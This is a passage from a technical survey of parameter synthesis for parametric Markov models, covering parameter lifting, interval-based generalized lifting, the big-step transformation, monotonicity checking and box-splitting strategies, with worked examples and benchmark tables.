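| Crowds, pMC | 2 | 104,512 | 123 | 6 | 2,038 |
| Crowds, pMC | 2 | 45,421,597 | 119 | 2,935 | – |
| Circuit of unreliable gates, pMC | 2 | 865,592 | 360 | 735 | – |
| Shared coin, pMDP | 2 | 4,112 | 108 | 113 | – |
| Zeroconf, pMDP | 2 | 494,930 | 403 | 2,400 | – |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, pMDP | 2 | 379 | 162 | under 1 | – |
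| Semi-autonomous vehicle, pMDP | 4 | 379 | 621,175 | 917 | – |

Merging equivalent states reduces the largest Crowds model from 45 million states to 120, and lifting timed out without this step, so the result is less impressive than the model's original size suggests. The circuit is better evidence that lifting scales to large models, since lifting took 735 seconds on the full model and 2,061 with merging. Quatmann and colleagues also tried an exact SMT solver on the pMCs, but it didn't reach 95% coverage on any of them, though they used a simple method of choosing boxes.

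They say lifting is fast because it keeps the transition probabilities simple, whereas state elimination can combine them into huge fractions, and because it uses fast numerical algorithms for ordinary MDPs. Adding parameters has little effect on the time for one box, but it can greatly increase the number of boxes, as in the two vehicle models.

A separate experiment measured how often loose bounds caused a box to remain undecided. The researchers divided each parameter space into 625 equal boxes and checked each box once. If a box remained undecided, they tested its corners to see whether it contained both good and bad valuations. For the circuit with 35,112 states, lifting decided 89.9% of the boxes and the corners showed that another 6.9% were mixed, leaving 3.2% unexplained. For the vehicle with four parameters, 35.4% were mixed and 5.3% were unexplained, the highest unexplained share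 among the eight models reported. On these models, most of the undecided boxes were mixed, so no method could have classified them as a whole. The grid was coarse, however, and loose bounds could matter more on smaller boxes near the boundary.

### Replacing the MDP with intervals

In 2025, Heck and colleagues removed most of the restrictions with generalized parameter lifting. Their method replaces each transition probability with the interval of values it takes over the box, which gives an interval Markov chain. For the running example, the intervals along the path to the goal are $[0.3,0.6]$, $[0.4,0.7]$ and $[0.6,0.7]$, and the bounds are again 0.072 and 0.294.

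The transition probabilities may now be any polynomials. For the combined step $p(1-p)$, the interval is $[0.21,0.25]$, which includes the maximum that the corner method missed. For each transition with a small polynomial, the tool computes the interval by using an SMT solver to find where the derivative is zero. For large polynomials, it uses interval arithmetic and bounds on the derivatives, which give an interval that may be slightly too wide but always contains the true range. Transformations that tighten the bounds rely on arbitrary polynomials being allowed, because they create transitions with complicated ones.

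Let $I(s,t)$ be the interval for the transition from $s$ to $t$, and let $x_s$ be the largest or smallest probability of reaching the target from $s$. This value is 1 at targets and 0 at states that cannot reach one. Elsewhere it satisfies the Bellman equation

$$x_s=\operatorname{opt}\Bigl\{\sum_t a_t\,x_t\ \Bigm|\ a_t\in I(s,t)\text{ for all }t,\ \ \sum_t a_t=1\Bigr\},$$

where "opt" is the maximum or the minimum. The numbers $a_t$ form the distribution chosen at $s$.

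A greedy rule finds the best distribution if the values $x_t$ are known. For the maximum, it gives every successor its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the successor of highest value. Suppose three successors have values 1, 0.5 and 0 and intervals $[0.1,0.5]$, $[0.2,0.6]$ and $[0.1,0.4]$. The lower bounds add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6. The first successor can receive 0.4 before reaching its upper bound, and the second gets the other 0.2. The distribution is then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with an average value of 0.7.

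Intervals can also make the bound looser, because they drop the dependencies between a state's transition probabilities. Suppose a state moves to three successors with probabilities $p/2$, $p/2$ and $1-p$, and the successors have values 1, 0 and 0.5. The average is $p/2+(1-p)/2=0.5$ for every $p$, and ordinary lifting finds exactly this value. For $p$ in $[0.2,0.8]$, the intervals are $[0.1,0.4]$, $[0.1,0.4]$ and $[0.2,0.8]$, which allow the distribution 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, whose average is 0.65. This cannot happen with only two successors, because one probability determines the other.

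Value iteration solves the equations by starting from a guess and repeatedly replacing each $x_s$ with the right-hand side. The result can serve as a proof only if the stopping rule is chosen carefully. Suppose a state reaches the goal with probability $5\cdot10^{-7}$, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The true value of $x_s$ for this state is 0.5. Starting from 0, the first update gives $5\cdot10^{-7}$, so a solver that stops once the change is below $10^{-6}$ would return that number. Quatmann and colleagues used value iteration with a precision of $10^{-6}$ and acknowledge that numerical instability is a known problem.

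A safer method computes one sequence of values from below and another from above, and stops when they are close. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a version for interval MDPs. For every state whose outcome is not already certain, this version starts the lower sequence at 0 and the upper sequence at 1. It solves the local optimisation separately for each sequence in every round.

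### Boxes that contain invalid valuations

Suppose a controller picks one of three actions with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, which must add up to one. If each ranges over $[0.1,0.9]$, most points in the box are not valid distributions. Ordinary lifting fails here because the coordinates of each corner add up to 0.3, 1.1, 1.9 or 2.7, so no corner is a valid action.

In the interval chain, the condition $\sum_t a_t=1$ excludes the invalid points. For example, $p_1$ can be at most 0.8, since the other two must each be at least 0.1. The bounds hold for every well-defined valuation in the box but don't apply to the others.

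Rewriting the controller as a sequence of two-way choices instead makes every valuation in the unit cube valid. But Heck and colleagues point out that the requirement "each action has probability between 0.1 and 0.9" then no longer corresponds to a box. Ordinary lifting therefore cannot check it directly.

### Boxes on which transitions can vanish

Like the constraints used for exact checks, the Bellman equations can have false solutions if a box is not graph-preserving. Take the sender that retries forever and let its probability of success range over $[0,1]$. Let $x$ be the minimum probability of delivery. The equation is

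$$x=\min_{0\le a\le1}\bigl(a+(1-a)\,x\bigr),$$

and every $x$ from 0 to 1 solves it, because $a=0$ gives $x=x$. The correct minimum is 0. Value iteration started at 0 stays at 0, but value iteration started at 1 stays at 1, so a method that approaches from both sides never finishes.

The cause is an end component, a set of states in which the chain can stay forever under some allowed choice of probabilities while still being able to move between all of them. In the example it is the single sending state. Heck and colleagues collapse each maximal end component, other than targets and states that cannot reach one, into a single state. The new state has a transition with interval $[0,1]$ to each outside state that the component could reach directly, plus one to failure, which represents staying inside forever. The sender's equation for the minimum then becomes

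$$x=\min\{a\cdot1+b\cdot0\mid a,b\in[0,1],\ a+b=1\},$$

whose only solution is 0. The equation for the maximum gives 1.

This change preserves both extreme values. For the minimum, the original chain can stay in the component forever, and the new state can move to failure, so both have probability 0. For the maximum, the original chain can move within the component until it leaves for the best outside state, and the new state can go there directly. MDP solvers have long used similar reductions. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) uses one reduction for the minimum and another for the maximum, whereas Heck and colleagues' transformation works for both.

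An end component can also exist only because of the relaxation. Suppose $s_0$ moves to $s_1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to the goal, while $s_1$ moves back to $s_0$ with probability $1-p$ and otherwise to the goal. For every $p$ in $[0,1]$, the chain reaches the goal with probability 1. But the interval chain allows $p=1$ at $s_0$ and $p=0$ at $s_1$, which makes it cycle forever, so the bounds after elimination are 0 and 1. If we split the interval at 0.5, then in each half one of the two states moves to the goal with probability at least 0.5. This removes the end component, and both halves give a probability of exactly 1.

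This treatment avoids dividing the box into the exponentially many pieces described earlier. Many of those pieces are not closed, so ordinary lifting could not handle them anyway. Support for vanishing transitions also allows parameters that take only the values 0 and 1, such as design options.

For the retrying sender, the minimum probability is 0 on $[0,1]$ but 1 on $[\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon]$, however small $\varepsilon > 0$ is. The wider box is appropriate only if the channel might never work.

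### What the generalization costs

Heck and colleagues compared the two methods on graph-preserving boxes that both support, counting only runs of more than one second. Generalized lifting took 1.46 times as long as ordinary lifting on average, with a median of 1.37. Most of the extra time comes from value iteration, where each round takes longer with intervals than with a fixed list of actions. In the hardest test on a circuit model with 13,727 states, both methods checked 131,069 boxes, which took 337 seconds with ordinary lifting and 436 with generalized lifting.

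The relative running times of generalized and ordinary lifting vary by model. On one small grid model, generalized lifting took 38 seconds and ordinary lifting took 11. Heck and colleagues did not investigate why. On a maze model with 15 parameters, generalized lifting finished in 741 seconds, while ordinary lifting ran out of memory.

The new method's advantage over ordinary lifting is clearest when one state has many parameters. Heck and colleagues built a chain that starts by choosing among $n$ branches. Branch $i$ has probability $p_i$ for $i<n$, the last branch takes the remaining probability, and branch $i$ reaches the goal with probability $1/i$. The task is to prove that the chain reaches the goal with probability at least 0.01. Ordinary lifting needs an action for each of the $2^{n-1}$ corners, so its time roughly doubles with each additional branch. At $n=23$, it has more than four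 million actions and takes 126 seconds, and from $n=24$ on, it exceeds the 32 GB memory limit. The interval chain needs only $n$ intervals for the same choice, and the new method takes under a second for every $n$ up to 32. It is just as fast on two boxes that ordinary lifting does not support, one where transitions can have probability zero and one that also contains invalid valuations.

The threshold in this test is easy to prove because every branch reaches the goal with probability at least $1/32\approx0.031$. The experiment therefore measures how the model's size grows, not how tight the bounds are.

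## Reducing the error from repeated parameters

In the running example, lifting gives an upper bound of 0.294, although the true maximum is 0.175, because it lets $p$ take different values at $s_0$ and $s_1$. If generalized lifting first splits at $p=0.4$, the bound on the part with $p\ge 0.4$ is still 0.252, so proving "below 0.2" requires checking at least six boxes: the whole box, the two parts, and three pieces of the part with $p\ge 0.4$. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so it helps to reduce the error before splitting. One can either rewrite the chain so that a parameter occurs at fewer states, or look for parameters that affect the probability in only one direction.

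### Merging steps that share a parameter

Heck and colleagues rewrite the chain with the big-step transformation. In the running example, it replaces the steps from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and from $s_1$ to $s_2$ with a single step of probability $p(1-p)$. This polynomial ranges over $[0.21,0.25]$, so the bounds for the whole chain are now $0.21\cdot0.6=0.126$ and $0.25\cdot0.7=0.175$. This is the true range, so one box is enough to prove that the probability is below 0.2.

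In general, the algorithm picks a state $\hat s$ and a parameter $p$. From $\hat s$, it explores a part of the chain that has no loops and in which every transition probability is a constant or a polynomial in $p$ alone. The states where this part ends are its exits. For each exit $t$, the algorithm creates a shortcut from $\hat s$ to $t$ with probability

$$\sum_{\text{paths from }\hat s\text{ to }t}\ \prod_{i}\mathcal{P}(s_{i-1},s_i).$$

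A single pass through the states, starting at $\hat s$, uses the probabilities of reaching each state's predecessors to compute the probability of reaching that state, without listing the paths.

State elimination also creates shortcuts, and completing it would make the bounds exact. But the remaining transition would then contain the whole solution function, which can be exponentially large. The big-step transformation stops at the next parameter, so each polynomial has only one variable and its range over an interval is much easier to compute.

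Shortcuts alone are not always enough. Heck and colleagues give the example of a commuter who cycles with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the bus. The bus is on time with probability 0.4, and the bicycle is on time exactly when the wind is favourable, which has probability 0.5. In the chain, the wind is determined before the transport, and $p$ is the same in either wind. The commuter is on time with probability $0.5p+0.4(1-p)$, which is at least 0.4 for every $p$ in $[0,1]$. Lifting, however, allows $p$ to take a different value in each wind. The worst case is to take the bus in a good wind and cycle in a bad one, which gives a lower bound of $0.5\cdot0.4+0.5\cdot0=0.2$.

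Shortcuts past the wind lead to "on time" and "late" with probability $0.5p$ each, and to the bus with probability $1-p$. Generalized lifting gives each of these probabilities its own interval, so it may choose 0 for "on time", 0.5 for "late" and 0.5 for the bus, and the lower bound is still 0.2. The algorithm therefore also groups transitions whose probabilities share a factor. Here it adds a "bicycle" state, which the chain enters with probability $p$ and leaves for "on time" or "late" with probability 0.5 each. The bicycle state has value 0.5 and the bus has value 0.4, so the lower bound rises to the exact value, 0.4.

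Grouping moves a parametric step ahead of a constant one. In a larger chain, this can bring together two steps with the same parameter and make another shortcut possible, so the algorithm alternates between shortcuts and grouping. Heck and colleagues prove that neither operation changes the reachability probability at any valuation or loosens the bounds on any box.

### Why different parameters stay in order

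This guarantee would fail if the algorithm also swapped steps with different parameters. One of the paper's examples amounts to tossing two coins, which land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and reaching the goal if they match. The solution function is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, whichever coin is tossed first. For $p$ in $[0.1,0.5]$ and $q$ in $[0.6,0.7]$, its true range is $[0.34,0.5]$. Lifting gives $[0.33,0.55]$ if the $p$-coin is tossed first and $[0.22,0.66]$ if the $q$-coin is tossed first.

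The second coin causes the error because its parameter occurs at two states, one for each result of the first toss, so it is better to toss the coin with the wider interval first. But the transformation has to work for every box, and which coin has the wider interval can differ between boxes. Both orders give valid bounds, so one could compute both and keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. Heck and colleagues leave this for future work.

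Keeping the order fixed also limits which steps the transformation can merge. If the three steps of the running example had probabilities $p$, $q$ and $1-p$, in that order, the solution function would be the same. But the step with $q$ would separate the two steps that depend on $p$, so the algorithm could not merge them and the bound would stay at 0.294.

### What the transformation saves

The experiment compares generalized lifting with and without the transformation. The models include protocols, unreliable circuits, a Bayesian network and several planning problems in which an agent, such as a robot, observes only part of its situation. For each model, Heck and colleagues used five boxes, in which all parameters range over $[0.2,1]$, $[0,0.8]$, $[0,1]$, $[10^{-6},1-10^{-6}]$ or $[0.1,0.9]$. They set demanding thresholds by running gradient descent, a local search method, and moving the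 best value it found by between 0.001% and 10%. Lifting then had to prove within an hour, using at most 32 GB of memory, that no valuation in the box crosses this threshold. They chose versions of each model that required at least one split and that lifting could solve in time in at least one case, so some tests were still too hard for both methods.

The table shows results without and with the transformation. The names nrp and refuel refer to two of the planning models.

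| Model | Parameters | Range of each | Margin | Boxes: without / with | Seconds: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nrp | 5 | $[0,1]$ | 10% | 1,194,257 / 1 | 74 / under 1 |
| nrp | 100 | $[0,1]$ | 0.001% | out of memory / 1 | – / 1 |
| refuel | 18 | $[10^{-6},1-10^{-6}]$ | 0.001% | 2,288,977 / 1 | 256 / under 1 |
| Herman's protocol, 8,008 states | 1 | $[0,1]$ | 0.001% | 80,383 / 32,725 | 674 / 361 |
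| Circuit, 5,447 states | 2 | $[0.1,0.9]$ | 0.001% | 97,753 / 57 | 101 / 20 |
| Circuit, 13,728 states | 2 | $[0,0.8]$ | 0.001% | 289 / 69 | 2 / 519 |
| File-transfer protocol, 3,984 states | 4 | $[0,1]$ | 1% | 118,281 / 118,281 | 276 / 469 |

The nrp model shows the largest gain. Lifting without the transformation ran out of memory with five parameters once the margin was 1% or less. After the transformation, a single box was almost always enough, even with 100 parameters. In one exception, with five parameters in $[0,0.8]$ and a margin of 0.01%, both versions ran out of memory.

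The transformation doesn't always save time, even when it greatly reduces the number of boxes. In the circuits, the shortcuts can have very large polynomials, one with 397 terms, which the current implementation handles slowly. On a larger circuit, the transformation cut the number of boxes from 131,069 to 117, but the running time rose from 865 to 982 seconds. On the file-transfer protocol, it saved no boxes and only added to the running time.

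In a few tests the number of boxes rises slightly, for example from 5,919,249 to 5,919,521 on a maze with 15 parameters. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the bounds on a given box. Different bounds can presumably lead the tool to split it along different sides.

### Parameters that push in one direction

In the running example, the probability always rises with $q$, so an algorithm looking for the maximum or the minimum needs to check only one end of $q$'s interval. In general, if the probability is monotone in $k$ of $n$ parameters, only $n-k$ dimensions of the box remain to be searched. If it is monotone in all of them, an ordinary model-checking run at a single corner is enough to determine whether the box is accepting.

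Deciding monotonicity exactly is co-ETR-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying the box. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* notes that the problem is coNP-hard even if every transition has its own parameter, so repeated parameters are not the only source of difficulty. The direct method is to compute the solution function, differentiate it and ask an SMT solver for a valuation where the derivative is negative, but the size of the function soon makes this too slow. Disproving monotonicity is often easier, since three valuations on a line can be enough. With $q=0.7$, the values $p=0.3$, $0.5$ and $0.6$ give probabilities of 0.147, 0.175 and 0.168, so the probability is not monotonic in $p$.

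Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019), in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?*, propose a state-by-state test that takes less computation but may be inconclusive. Suppose the chain moves from $s$ to $t$ with probability $x$ and otherwise to $u$. If $t$ is at least as likely as $u$ to reach the goal for every valuation in the box, then raising $x$ at $s$ never lowers the probability of reaching the goal, so $s$ is locally increasing in $x$. If every state where $x$ occurs is locally increasing, the overall probability never falls as $x$ rises.

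To see why, write $n_s$ for the expected number of visits to $s$ and $z_{s'}$ for the probability of reaching the goal from $s'$. The derivative of the solution function is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\sum_s n_s\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial\mathcal{P}(s,s')}{\partial x}\,z_{s'}.$$

The inner sum is the local effect at $s$. Since $n_s$ is never negative, the derivative can be negative only if some local effect is negative. For $q$ in the running example, only $s_2$ contributes, and the derivative is $p(1-p)$. For $p$, $s_0$ contributes $(1-p)q$ and $s_1$ contributes $-pq$, so the derivative is $q(1-2p)$. The local effects have opposite signs, so the test returns "unknown". It also returns "unknown" on $[0.3,0.5]$, even though the probability rises with $p$ there.

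### Ordering the states

The local test needs to know which of two successors is more likely to reach the goal. Computing both solution functions would answer this but defeat the purpose, so Spel and colleagues derive as much of the order as they can from the graph. A state's value is an average of its successors' values, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If the chain has no loops, the algorithm starts at the goal and works backwards. In the running example, $s_2$ lies between failure and the goal, $s_1$ between failure and $s_2$, and $s_0$ between failure and $s_1$. This gives the order

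$$\text{failure}\le s_0\le s_1\le s_2\le\text{goal},$$

without using any numbers. The basic procedure takes time proportional to the number of transitions.

When the graph does not determine the order of two successors, the algorithm makes three copies of the order so far, one where the first successor is better, one where the second is better, and one where they are equal. If all three lead to the same conclusion about a parameter, it doesn't matter which is right. Otherwise the algorithm tries to rule some of them out, for example by testing a few valuations or by giving a solver the equations for a small part of the chain. To handle loops, it either eliminates states or uses the averaging rule in reverse, so if a state has two successors and one is worse than the state, the other must be better.

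The method found the monotone parameters in all six benchmark families that have them. On a Zeroconf model with 102,404 states, the check took 3 seconds, while Storm could not compute the solution function within four hours even for a version a quarter of that size. For each of the other four families, 100 sampled valuations showed that it is not monotone. The method has difficulty with smaller boxes in these families, where a parameter may well be monotone even though the graph still gives conflicting local effects.

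When the order comes from the graph alone, it also holds if each state has its own parameter values. Lifting then picks the same end of a monotone parameter's interval at every state, so this parameter causes no error. Accordingly, Spel and colleagues report that, for a single box, checking one Markov chain is typically only about 20% faster than checking the lifted MDP. The gain is larger when the parameter space is divided into accepting and rejecting boxes. On Crowds and Zeroconf, their method was up to ten times faster than lifting for coverage above 90%, because it needed fewer model-checking runs.

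### Finding a near-optimal valuation with a proof

Monotonicity is more useful in searching for the best valuation. In *Finding Provably Optimal Markov Chains*, Spel, Junges and Katoen seek a valuation whose probability is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and a proof of this. The basic algorithm tests single valuations, records the best probability found so far, and uses lifting to compute an upper bound for each box. It discards any box whose bound is no higher than the best probability and splits the others. It stops when no remaining bound exceeds the best probability by more than $\varepsilon$.

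In the running example with $\varepsilon=0.06$, monotonicity in $q$ first shrinks the box to the line $q=0.7$. Splitting at $p=0.45$ gives upper bounds of 0.2205 and 0.231 for the two halves. At the midpoint of the second half, $p=0.525$, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.1746. This is provably within 0.06 of the maximum, because no valuation can exceed 0.231. The true shortfall is about 0.0004, so nearly all the work goes into proving that the value is close enough to the maximum. Without monotonicity, the algorithm would also have used the midpoint of the $q$-interval, where the same $p$ gives 0.162, which is too low to stop.

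Each technique also improves the other. Lifting computes bounds for every state, and if the lower bound of one state is at least the upper bound of another, the first state's value is at least the second's. In one of the paper's examples, two states have values $p^2+(1-p)q$ and $q(1-q)$, with $p$ in $[1/2,2/3]$ and $q$ in $[1/2,3/4]$. The fast graph rules cannot order them, but lifting shows that the first value is at least 1/2 and the second at most 3/8. Local monotonicity, in turn, determines which end of the interval to use at a state, so the MDP has fewer choices. Bounds and orderings remain valid when a box is split, and the tighter bounds on the smaller boxes may reveal more monotone parameters.

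The table compares this combination with lifting alone, with a limit of 30 minutes and 32 GB. Evade and Maze are planning models.

| Model | Parameters | $\varepsilon$ | Lifting alone (s) | With monotonicity (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRP | 10 | 0.1 | 85 | 11 |
| NRP | 14 | 0.1 | out of memory | 718 |
| Evade | 561 | 0.05 | out of memory | 22 |
| Maze | 9,999 | 0.1 | under 1 | 166 |
| Maze | 9,999 | 0.05 | timeout | 182 |
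| Herman's protocol, 290,728 states | 1 | 0.1 | 35 | 128 |
| Herman's protocol, 290,728 states | 1 | 0.05 | 54 | timeout |

The checker proves that the Maze model is monotone in all its parameters, so only one valuation is left to test. With the looser tolerance, however, lifting alone needs only one box, so the monotonicity check is unnecessary. Herman's protocol is not monotone in its only parameter, so the extra bounds computed for the checker bring no benefit.

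NRP is also monotone in all its parameters, but the checker proves this for only one. With 15 parameters, the combined method times out even at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The big-step transformation handles the 100-parameter NRP model in about a second with a far smaller margin. The machines and tasks differ, but the gap is so large that rewriting the chain is clearly the better approach for this model.

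## Which boxes to check, how to split them, and what it costs

Tighter bounds settle larger boxes, but no bound can settle a box that contains both good and bad valuations, so a synthesis tool has to choose where to split. The 2011 loop always checked a largest box and halved it if the check failed. *PROPhESY* (Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool of the same name that tests single valuations first and uses the results to choose the boxes. Later versions use Storm for these tests and for parameter lifting.

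### Sampling before checking

PROPhESY repeats the following steps:

1. Test some valuations, at first on a coarse grid or at random, and later between good and bad valuations, to locate the threshold more closely.
2. Propose a box in which all tested valuations agree, and guess that it is accepting or rejecting accordingly.
3. Try to prove the guess, with lifting or an SMT solver.
4. If the proof succeeds, add the box to the results. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the tested valuations. Split any box that remains undecided.
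5. Stop when the decided boxes reach the coverage target.

In the running example with "below 0.15", the first seven boxes that the 2011 loop checks are all mixed, so none of them can be decided. Testing four valuations is enough to show this. At $p=0.375$, the probability is 0.141 for $q=0.6$ and 0.164 for $q=0.7$. At $p=0.525$, it is 0.1496 and 0.175 for the same values of $q$. The smallest four boxes are strips in which $p$ spans 0.075. Two of them meet at $p=0.375$ and the other two at $p=0.525$, so every strip contains a good and a bad valuation.

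The guess also saves checks. A loop that always tries "accepting" first wastes a check on every rejecting box.

Junges and colleagues illustrate the loop with a simulated die. It uses two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and shows a two with probability

$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

This probability must be at least 3/20. Fair coins give 1/6. After sampling a grid, PROPhESY proposes a box that contains only bad samples, but the verifier finds a counterexample at $p=0.45$, $q=0.52$, where the probability is about 0.155. The verifier then proves the claim for some smaller boxes and finds counterexamples in others. One box at the edge stays undecided because the verifier runs out of time.

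Lifting cannot supply such counterexamples directly, because the policy that crosses the threshold may not correspond to any valuation. But knowing which end of each interval the policy uses can help in deciding what to split.

Small boxes may contain no samples, in which case PROPhESY guesses from the nearest tested valuation or decided box. If a box guessed to be rejecting shares a side with an accepting box, the guess can be right only if the threshold runs exactly along that side. Because this is rare, Junges and colleagues consider it reasonable to shrink or split the box.

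### Equal pieces or large rectangles

Equal splitting cuts a box into equal parts until all samples in each part give the same result. The corners of the resulting boxes usually have simple fractions as coordinates, with powers of two as denominators. But the cuts don't depend on where the samples lie, so the method may need many more boxes than necessary.

The alternative, called growing rectangles, starts at a corner of the parameter space and looks for the largest box that contains this corner and only one kind of sample. An optimistic version extends the box until it meets a sample of the other kind, while a pessimistic version ends it at a sample of the same kind.

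For example, among the nine valuations tested earlier, with $p$ at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 and $q$ at 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, the corner $(0.6,0.7)$ is bad for "below 0.15". The pessimistic version proposes the box $[0.45,0.6]\times[0.65,0.7]$, which covers a quarter of the area. The smallest probability in this box is $0.6\cdot0.4\cdot0.65=0.156$, so the box is rejecting. The optimistic version extends the box to $p=0.3$ and $q=0.6$, because the good samples lie only on those two edges, so it wrongly proposes the whole parameter space as rejecting.

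Whether the pessimistic candidate can be proved also depends on the verifier. An SMT solver can prove it, but ordinary lifting gives a lower bound of only $0.45\cdot0.4\cdot0.65=0.117$ and leaves it undecided. After the big-step transformation, lifting gives the exact value, 0.156, as its lower bound.

Large candidates cover the space quickly when their checks succeed, but those checks fail more often, and the pieces left between the candidates can be awkward. Growing rectangles can also miss one kind of box entirely. For "below 0.17", all four corners of the example box are good and the bad valuations lie around the middle of the edge $q=0.7$, so no box grown from a corner would be a candidate for "rejecting". The method therefore needs equal splitting as a fallback.

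Dehnert and colleagues found that which of the two methods is faster depends strongly on the model. On a file-transfer protocol, they covered over 97% of the parameter space in 80 iterations. The first version of their tool supported at most two parameters and also offered candidate regions bounded by slanted lines. Boxes are easier to generate in higher dimensions, and lifting requires them, but they approximate a diagonal threshold poorly.

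### Splitting one parameter or all of them

Suppose we want to prove "below 0.2" for the running example with ordinary lifting. On a box where $p$ ranges over $[a,b]$ and $q$ over $[0.6,0.7]$, the upper bound is $0.7\,b(1-a)$. The table compares well-chosen cuts with plain bisection, both without splitting the range of $q$.

| Cuts | Interval for $p$ | Upper bound | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | $[0.3,0.6]$ | 0.2940 | no |
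| Well chosen | $[0.3,0.4]$ | 0.1960 | yes |
| | $[0.4,0.6]$ | 0.2520 | no |
| | $[0.4,0.47]$ | 0.1974 | yes |
| | $[0.47,0.53]$ | 0.1966 | yes |
| | $[0.53,0.6]$ | 0.1974 | yes |
| Bisection | $[0.3,0.45]$ | 0.2205 | no |
| | $[0.45,0.6]$ | 0.2310 | no |
| | $[0.3,0.375]$ | 0.1838 | yes |
| | $[0.375,0.45]$ | 0.1969 | yes |
| | $[0.45,0.525]$ | 0.2021 | no |
| | $[0.525,0.6]$ | 0.1995 | yes |
| | $[0.45,0.4875]$ | 0.1877 | yes |
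| | $[0.4875,0.525]$ | 0.1883 | yes |

The well-chosen cuts take six checks and end with four boxes, while bisection takes nine and ends with five. Three boxes cannot be enough because, starting from 0.3, the first can reach at most $p\approx0.408$, the second 0.483 and the third 0.552. Cutting the whole box into the four final pieces at once would take only five checks, but the right cuts are not known in advance.

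Halving both parameter ranges whenever a check fails is much worse. The check fails on the whole box and on each of its four parts. Of the next 16 boxes, 15 succeed, and the last is split into four boxes that succeed. This takes 25 checks and ends with 19 boxes. Splitting $q$ doesn't help here because the boxes that contain $q=0.7$ are as hard to prove as before.

The policy found by lifting uses two values of $p$ but only one of $q$, so it makes sense to split $p$. But if the goal is to partition the space for "below 0.15", $q$ matters too, because the threshold curve depends on both parameters.

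In their 2016 experiments, Quatmann and colleagues split undecided boxes into equal parts. If every side is halved, a box with 15 parameters becomes 32,768 pieces. Heck and colleagues split along four parameters at a time, which gives 16 pieces, and their preliminary experiments suggested that the exact number of parameters matters little. Splitting along one parameter at a time creates the fewest pieces per step but can add failed checks. If a box with two parameters has to be quartered anyway, halving it first takes seven checks instead of five.

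Splitting can also help find the best valuation. Chi and colleagues use DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", which balances exploring the whole space with refining promising boxes. DIRECT can choose its splits without a limit on how steeply the function can change, but such a limit is needed to turn its result into a guarantee.

### What each additional parameter costs

A rough estimate shows why dimension matters so much. Scale the parameter space to a cube with sides of length 1 and cut it into boxes of side $\delta$, which gives $\delta^{-n}$ boxes for $n$ parameters. The valuations at which the probability equals the threshold usually form a surface with $n-1$ dimensions. Like the surfaces where the optimal policy changes, it crosses on the order of

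$$\delta^{-(n-1)}$$

boxes, and those boxes stay undecided. Each has volume $\delta^n$, so together they cover a share of roughly $\delta$.

Halving every side multiplies the total number of boxes by $2^n$ and the number of undecided boxes by about $2^{n-1}$, but it only halves the undecided volume. To leave 5% of the volume undecided, the side length $\delta$ has to be about 1/20, which gives about 20 undecided boxes for two parameters, 8,000 for four and 1.28 billion for eight.

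This estimate doesn't account for the surface's area or the quality of the bounds. It is too pessimistic if the surface only cuts off a corner of the parameter space or lies entirely outside it. In one model of a failing computer system, lifting decided the whole space almost instantly. The estimate is also too pessimistic if some parameters barely affect the result, because a loop with a good splitting rule can avoid splitting their ranges.

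The estimate can be too low if the bounds are loose, because boxes near the surface then stay undecided even if the surface does not cross them. In the 2016 experiments on the semi-autonomous vehicle, going from two parameters to four multiplied the number of checked boxes by about 3,800, while the estimate gives a factor of 400.

Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit of lifting at about 15 parameters, unless the dependencies between states have little influence on the result.

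### Measured coverage

Junges and colleagues ran PROPhESY for up to an hour per model, with lifting and with two kinds of SMT query, one using the solution function and the other using a variable for each state. The table gives the time to reach 98% coverage, or the coverage after an hour if it stayed below 98%. The SMT column shows the better result from the two queries.

| Model | Parameters | States | Lifting | SMT |
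|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman's protocol, 3 processes | 1 | 9 | 55% | 0.2 s |
| Herman's protocol, 5 processes | 1 | 33 | 66% | 1.3 s |
| Herman's protocol, 9 processes | 1 | 513 | 56% | 0% |
| Circuit of unreliable gates | 2 | 178 | 0.5 s | 358 s |
| Larger version of the circuit | 2 | 1,697,732 | 1,861 s | 0% |
| Wireless network scheduling | 8 | 52 | 12% | 32% |

For Herman's protocol with five processes, the requirement sets a threshold of 5 on the expected time until only one token is left. Lifting covered 64% of the parameter space within milliseconds but only two percentage points more in the rest of the hour. Both SMT methods reached 99% within 15 seconds.

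A likelier reason that lifting stalls is that every process passes on its token with the same probability $p$, so $p$ occurs throughout the chain and the bounds are loose. Dimension cannot be the reason, because with one parameter the threshold consists of only a few points. With seven processes, an SMT solver proved in 53 seconds that the interval $[0.28,0.35]$ is rejecting for "at least 5", while lifting could not decide it. But lifting proved $[0.8,0.9]$ accepting in about 10 milliseconds, while neither SMT method finished within two minutes.

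Lifting is clearly better on the circuits. It covered 99% of the small circuit's parameter space within a second with a threshold of 0.1, mainly because the border between good and bad valuations lies in a corner. It was also the fastest method with a threshold of 0.3, which required more checks.

On the largest circuit, lifting took 54 seconds to cover 50% of the parameter space, 254 seconds to cover 90% and 1,861 seconds to cover 98%. Most of the time went into raising coverage from 90% to 98%. Each step cuts the undecided share to a fifth, so by the estimate for two parameters, each should need about five times as many boxes. The actual time rose by factors of 4.7 and 7.3. Checking boxes took about 60% of the total time and choosing them took another 33%, so better candidates are worthwhile only if they can be found quickly.

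Results with eight parameters vary widely. Jansen and colleagues report that the loop covered 80–90% of the space for three Bayesian networks in about 100 to 1,000 seconds. The scheduling model also has eight parameters and only 52 states, but lifting covered 12% of its space in an hour. For eight parameters, the estimate gives about 78,000 undecided boxes at 80% coverage and 10 million at 90%.

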